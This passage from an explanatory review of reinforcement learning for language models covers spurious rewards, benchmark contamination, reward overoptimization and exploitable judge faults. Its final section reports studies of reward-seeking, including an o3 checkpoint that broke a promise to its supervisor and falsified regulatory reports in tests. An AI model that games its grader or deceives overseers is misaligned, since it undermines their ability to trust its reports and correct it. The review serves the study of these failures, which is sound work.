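If translations with similar scores on the other metrics usually get 84 from COMET, a translation that COMET scores at 88 is marked down to about 84. This correction needs no human ratings, but it can't remove a mistake that all the metrics share. It raised the result only slightly against the strongest opponents, from 0.678 to 0.685, and hardly at all over all opponents. The best of 18 variants reached 0.866 over all opponents, compared with COMET's 0.828, but choosing it after seeing the results probably exaggerates the gain.

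Pombal and colleagues expect indirect interference to be milder than direct interference. That may not hold for long reinforcement learning runs, since MetricX failed badly when it was the only reward in the WALAR experiments.

### Training on coin flips

A control experiment cast doubt on many reported gains in mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems with different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

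| The reward is 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| The answer matches the original model's majority vote | +27.1 | |
| The answer matches a label chosen because it is wrong | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A random draw succeeds (50% chance) | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| The response has an answer in a box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Random rewards gave nearly three quarters of the improvement on MATH-500 that rewards based on true answers did. They also worked when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%. But they did little for Llama and OLMo models and made some worse.

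The result is surprising because a random reward carries no information about the output. The average update should therefore be zero, just as a baseline in REINFORCE adds nothing to the average update. This holds even if most of the model's answers are right, because most of the answers that training makes less likely are then right too.

Gupta and Joshi describe the same point in terms of a checker's error rates. If $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that it rewards and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects, random errors scale the learning signal by

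$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

A coin flip has $\rho^+=\rho^-=0.5$, so $J=0$ and the model should only drift. One study in their review found this with Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family as Qwen2.5-Math. The model learned nothing when 50% of the questions had flipped rewards, but with 40% flipped it reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Something about Qwen2.5-Math or its training must explain why it behaves differently.

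### Amplified habits and clipping

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

Other ways of encouraging code also worked. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, though the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code does not explain all of the improvement, however. When the researchers stopped rewarding answers containing "python", the reward for boxed answers no longer helped, but the reward for wrong labels raised MATH-500 scores as much as before. They suggest that training also reduced repetition.

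To explain how a random reward could favour any habit, they point to GRPO's clipping. Suppose the clipping limit is 20% and the advantage is equally likely to be positive or negative. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further decreases but still allows increases. This pulls most tokens back towards where they started, but a very likely token can only be pulled up:

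| Starting probability | Clipping pulls it up below | Clipping pulls it down above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 (impossible) |

In this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, which helps if its usual approach is good. With clipping, random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points. Without clipping, Shao and colleagues saw no reliable gain over about 650 steps, though some runs improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but they present clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

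### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is *contaminated* if its questions were in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each problem and checking whether they could write the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
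| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. In one example, the related Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which is about perfect powers and $2^{24}$, and answered it correctly.

The pattern fits the results of Shao and colleagues. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, training with rewards other than the true answers changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. However, they report that the model stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems were changed, which memorised answers alone can't explain.

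For a clean test, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions and trained on problems with five or ten steps. Because exact decimal answers are hard to hit, a response $a$ earned partial credit for being close to the true answer $b$:

$$r=1-\tfrac12\min(|a-b|,\,1)-\tfrac12\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which eventually surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains with five steps, and these gains faded with ten steps.

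Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Long arithmetic is difficult for this model, so if random rewards help only strong models, we would expect them to fail here too. Contamination is also compatible with clipping, which Wu and colleagues argue strengthens memorised answers because the model already gives them a high probability.

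*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that seem to trigger memorisation. But it treats as leaked any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions that the model had really learned to solve.

### Stronger models

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. When they repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found.

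They also calculate that the ordinary part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This is weaker evidence than it seems, and weaker than the training runs, because with random rewards the ordinary part averages out to about zero. If clipping added a steady push one seventeenth the size of the random noise, the total push would equal the accumulated noise after about $17^2\approx 290$ independent updates, since noise grows only with the square root of their number.

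Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. Without clipping, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve, and neither did Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions.

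Their theory explains stability better than improvement. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ rollouts for a problem are correct. With true rewards, the correct rollouts' rewards exceed the group mean by a combined $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. Chen and colleagues show that random rewards reduce this total by

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

On average, random rewards remove the entire advantage that correct rollouts originally had. With 16 rollouts, the variance of this loss is 1.0 if eight are correct and 0.44 if 14 are, which could explain why stronger models train more smoothly. But the variance is also 0.44 if only two are correct, and these formulas include no mechanism that would raise accuracy.

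The Llama result does not rule out contamination either. Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama and the model it learned from show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The failure of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to improve suggests that contamination isn't enough by itself, but this doesn't mean the gains would occur without it. However, Shao and colleagues saw that model improve with random rewards, though more slowly.

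### What is still disputed

Researchers still disagree about whether clipping causes the gains and how much of them is real. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the untrained model's score, so much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to its score without the template. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt, a baseline that requires no training.

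The latest version of *Spurious Rewards*, from 2026, acknowledges that gains from random rewards may not reflect "genuine capability improvements". It recommends testing several model families and including random or otherwise uninformative rewards as controls. To determine what causes the gains, researchers would need repeated runs with and without clipping, new questions, and the best available prompt for the original model.

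### A control for open-ended writing

Chang and colleagues ran such a control for their BLEU experiment, giving each rollout a random reward between 0 and 1. The table shows average scores on their four benchmarks of user questions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 |

Random rewards account for at most one of the ten points that the larger model gained with BLEU, and they made the smaller model worse, so BLEU evidently gave these models useful information. These are general Qwen models, not the mathematical version that improved so much in the other experiments. The researchers did not report a random-reward run for Llama.

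This control can't show whether the BLEU-trained model wrote better or only matched the preferences of the language model that graded it. A useful second control would reward only length or formatting, which could show how much of the score a model can gain through style.

### Which results hold up

These controls most weaken the claim that models learned new mathematics from their own votes or confidence. Shao and colleagues found that rewards based on majority votes raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 only 5.7 points more than random rewards did. Zuo and colleagues' largest gains from majority voting came from the same model, as did EMPO's gains in mathematics. Both sets of gains included benchmarks that the model had partly memorised, though the votes may still have helped.

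Shao and colleagues also tried Zuo's method on ten models. It worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on Llama or OLMo. Zuo and colleagues had reported a 15-point gain on MATH-500 for Llama-3.1-8B. Contamination probably doesn't explain that gain, because Llama could complete so few of the problems. The Llama gain is therefore better evidence for voting than the larger gains on Qwen.

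Memorised questions do little to weaken the evidence that training on majority votes can eventually collapse. They might raise a score, but they don't explain why a model starts giving the same answer to every problem, and researchers saw collapses in several model families. Correct rewards are also still valuable, since they improved Qwen on newly generated arithmetic.

Outside mathematics, the human comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues remain good evidence that training improved the text, because people judged the outputs directly. ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA and GSM8K is weaker evidence because a pretrained model may have seen these public benchmarks, so the method needs testing on newly written questions.

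## Why the reward rises while quality falls

Training on ROUGE alone led to unreadable summaries, training on MetricX alone to translations in the wrong language, and training on confidence to repetition or very short answers. The reward rose each time. These rewards work in very different ways, but training on any of them makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward overrates them.

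### Selection on error

Suppose the reward $r$ for an output is its true quality $q$ plus an error $e$. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Over all outputs, the errors average zero. But an output with a very high reward probably has a favourable error as well as high quality, so its expected quality is lower than its reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid r]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\;r$$

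Here $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. They are equal in this example, so half of a high reward is error. If the standard deviation of error were twice that of quality, four fifths of a high reward would be error.

Errors like these make the reward exaggerate the improvement, but they don't make quality fall. Quality falls only if some bad outputs score extremely well. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a quality of −3 but gets a reward of 10. The table shows what happens when best-of-N selection keeps the output with the highest reward.

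| Outputs drawn | Reward, ordinary errors | Quality, ordinary errors | Reward, with the rare type | Quality, with the rare type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.62 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −1.05 |

With 1,000 draws, there is a 63% chance that at least one output is of the rare type, in which case an output of that type almost certainly has the highest reward and is selected. A test before training could easily miss this problem, because the rare type lowers the correlation between reward and quality only from 0.71 to 0.67, and a random sample of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing none of them. Reinforcement learning can do more damage than selection, because a policy that samples such an output once becomes more likely to generate similar ones.

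### Gold and proxy reward models

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen quality peak and then decline as they optimised harder, but human ratings cost too much to trace such curves in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label the better response in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N selection, and scored the results with the gold model.

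They measured how far the policy had moved by the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$. For best-of-N selection, the divergence is $\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$, so 16 draws give a distance of 1.35. The gold scores followed two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

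The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains shrink. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best-of-N score is $d-0.2d^2$. Its slope, $1-0.4d$, reaches zero at a distance of $d=2.5$.

| Outputs drawn | Distance | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
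| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

With these values, selection would undo all its gains only after drawing about 200 billion responses, which nobody would do in practice. A policy in training has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at a distance of 2.7 and returns to zero at 7.4.

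Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it successfully on 60,000. They argue that ordinary noise can't explain a falling gold score, and attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when making an answer longer no longer improves it.

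Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they allowed more optimisation before the gold score peaked, and the peak was higher. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but going over the same comparisons four times didn't. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

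Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further than best-of-N selection did for the same increase in proxy score, although it eventually reached a higher gold score. A safe distance for one method therefore can't be used to set a safe distance for the other.

The gold model is the main weakness of this design. It had the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, so it probably shared some of their faults, and an output that both scored too highly would count as an improvement. Quality might peak earlier if people judged it.

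### Later findings

According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers found in 2024 that the same rise and fall occurs with methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. The paper also says that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. Developers therefore can't yet use the size of a dataset to predict how far they can safely optimise.

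Lai and colleagues compared two reward models with nearly the same benchmark accuracy, and only one of them led to a collapse. This casts doubt on the idea that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, which Gao and colleagues suspected and found weak evidence for. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar results because average accuracy reflects all of a reward's faults, while training depends on the few that the policy can exploit.

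### Random and systematic errors

The distinction between random and systematic errors is central to Gupta and Joshi's review. They call an error random if it is equally likely for all outputs that are equally correct, and systematic if it depends on some property of the output, such as a word or a format. A policy can learn to exploit only systematic errors, because it can learn to produce the property they depend on.

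Egashira and colleagues planted faults in a checker for arithmetic problems. A policy trained with a correct checker solved 85.6% of the problems. When the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the figure fell to 0.6%. When it instead accepted wrong answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A fault that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the policy never learned to exploit it.

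The damage depended on how often the policy already wrote the trigger and on how much extra reward it earned. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses nearly the same rule to predict how any behaviour spreads under GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a share $f$ of rollouts and has an average advantage of $\bar A$, each batch raises the logarithm of its weight by

$$\Delta w=c\,f\,\bar A$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the training recipe. A fault present in 5% of rollouts with an average advantage of 1 gets a push of $0.05c$. One present in 0.1% of rollouts with an advantage of 3 gets only $0.003c$. The push grows as the behaviour spreads, until nearly all the rollouts in a group share it and none has an advantage over the rest. In the Beam project, frequency and advantage together predicted changes during training more accurately than frequency alone.

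Automatic judges have faults of this kind that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase could make judges accept worthless answers, on average 80.6% of the time for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. In one training run with a vulnerable judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs.

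In more open-ended tasks, the policy may take longer to exploit the fault in the reward. When researchers planted eight biases in judges that graded against rubrics, policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A short trial run could therefore make a faulty reward look safe.

Random errors do much less harm, but they still do some. A policy stayed within 2 points of its score with correct rewards when every rollout's reward was flipped in up to 15% of groups, but flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's standardisation probably explains some of the difference. If all eight answers to a question are right, flipping all eight rewards leaves every advantage at zero, while flipping just one gives that correct answer an advantage of −2.65.

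The model matters as well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty discourages all movement away from the starting policy, whether it improves the outputs or exploits the reward. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping training sooner. At each distance, it also raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They caution that other training settings might give a different result. In the voting experiments of He and colleagues, a small penalty delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

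The penalty can also make random errors in the reward more harmful. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly half the time, and $\beta$ (now the weight of the penalty) is 0.5. With correct rewards, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/0.5}=7.4$, raising accuracy to 88%. If random errors flip 30% of the rewards, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.4. The odds then rise by a factor of only $e^{0.4/0.5}=2.2$, and accuracy stops at 69% however long training lasts.

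Early stopping requires no extra computation, but finding the peak in quality takes human ratings or true answers, since the reward keeps rising past it. A rough estimate may be enough if quality changes little near the peak. In the invented best-of-N example, stopping anywhere between distances of 2 and 3 keeps at least 96% of the peak. Shafayat and colleagues likewise found a good stopping point with only a small set of true answers. The estimate has to be more accurate when quality collapses suddenly.

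### Larger and combined reward models

A more accurate reward usually helps, but often by less than its accuracy suggests. Among the results that Gupta and Joshi collect, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another comparison, a trained checker was far more accurate than a rule-based one, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points.

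Larger reward models also have to start from larger pretrained models, which may not be available. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) therefore combines several reward models in an ensemble. Suppose three models score a bad output at 10, −3 and −3. Using either the average, 1.3, or the minimum, −3, gives a much lower reward than the one mistaken score of 10. Taking the minimum is safer, but a single score that is too low can then penalize a good output. Neither rule helps if all three models score a bad output at 10.

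Errors that the models share are the main limit. If the errors of $k$ models have the same variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their scores reduces the error variance only as much as

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent models would. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges were worth about two independent votes. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. The developer would pay for nine judgements per rollout and get the benefit of two.

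More elaborate ways of combining judges have had mixed results. One method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and resisted two known tricks, but in another study such methods closed at most 11% of the gap between correlated and independent judges. Neither study trained a policy on the combined verdicts.

### Updating the reward

If the trouble comes from outputs that the reward model never saw, developers can collect new outputs, have people compare them, and retrain it. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, should give

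$$R(d)=d\,\big(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k\big)$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a single run to a distance of 4 ends with a gold score of 1.23. Four stages of length 1 would each add 1, for a total of 4. This assumes that each new reward model is as good for the current policy as the first was for the original, and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test this result. RIVAL's translation experiments were less encouraging, since GPT-4o's ratings fell again in the third round.

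Gupta and Joshi report that, in mathematics, retraining a judge on the tricks that fooled it cut the average number of wrongly accepted outputs per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. But a new search found other tricks that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at every tenth training step, policies that had levelled off below full accuracy eventually recovered. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it at every second step, and even then the policy kept writing the trigger. If people are the only reliable checkers, preventing a collapse would require them to judge half of all the rollouts.

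Judges of written work may also become less reliable during training. In one experiment with medical questions, a policy was trained on rubric scores from a weak judge. The share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. However, other judges that didn't use the rubric preferred the original model's response for 78.4% of prompts, which suggests the rubric itself was at fault.

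### Combining signals with different faults

Different kinds of signals are less likely to fail on the same outputs than similar reward models are. For example, WALAR's language check caught translations that MetricX overrated. In mathematics, one project combined majority voting with Lean, software that verifies formal proofs. One of its models averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks when trained with this reward and 35.56 when trained with true answers.

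Even a poor second signal can help if its influence is limited. Gupta and Joshi describe a tool for which only 25–39% of the answers it approved were right. Weighting votes by its verdicts beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the verdicts to discard answers made the results worse.

No tool can verify a summary or a letter the way a proof checker verifies a proof, so developers have to combine fallible signals. They also have to choose how to weight them, which for WALAR required human translations. The evidence for most countermeasures is thin. Of the 58 studies in the review, only seven tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

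### Learning to please the grader

The countermeasures so far treat each fault separately. A capable policy might learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Such *reward-seeking* is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking policy behaves just like one that follows their intentions.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and company leaders who prefer double ones. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If $R_1$ is the share of programs with single quotation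 marks when the grader prefers them, and $R_2$ the share when the leaders do, the effect is

$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The contrast is necessary because documents about the grader alone could lead a model to infer that users want the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. It identified the right target in most tests, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

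They then applied it to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, though the increase was clear in only two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. The checkpoints' choices in conflicts between users, leaders and European law changed much less, so the later ones had not just become more responsive to the documents in general.

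Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it was trained on any documents as it did after training on documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task. Those documents therefore didn't make it less honest, while documents about a grader that rewards honesty had a large effect. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

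These results come from one training run, mostly on coding tasks, and from a model without the safety training that a released product would have. The documents may also have differed in ways that favoured the grader. A smaller experiment, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), didn't find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

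Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to test arguments about those pressures that have so far been mostly qualitative.

More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* supports this hypothesis with a toy model in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant, no matter how rare it is at first. The model can't show how much variety this would take in a real training run.

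The Beam formula gives a rough idea of why task variety could matter. Suppose a batch has equal numbers of rollouts from ten kinds of task, each with its own shortcut that appears in 10% of that task's rollouts. Each shortcut then appears in 1% of the batch. If reasoning about the grader appears in 2% of all rollouts and has the same average advantage, it gets twice the push of any one shortcut. With only one kind of task, the shortcut would get five times the push of reasoning about the grader.
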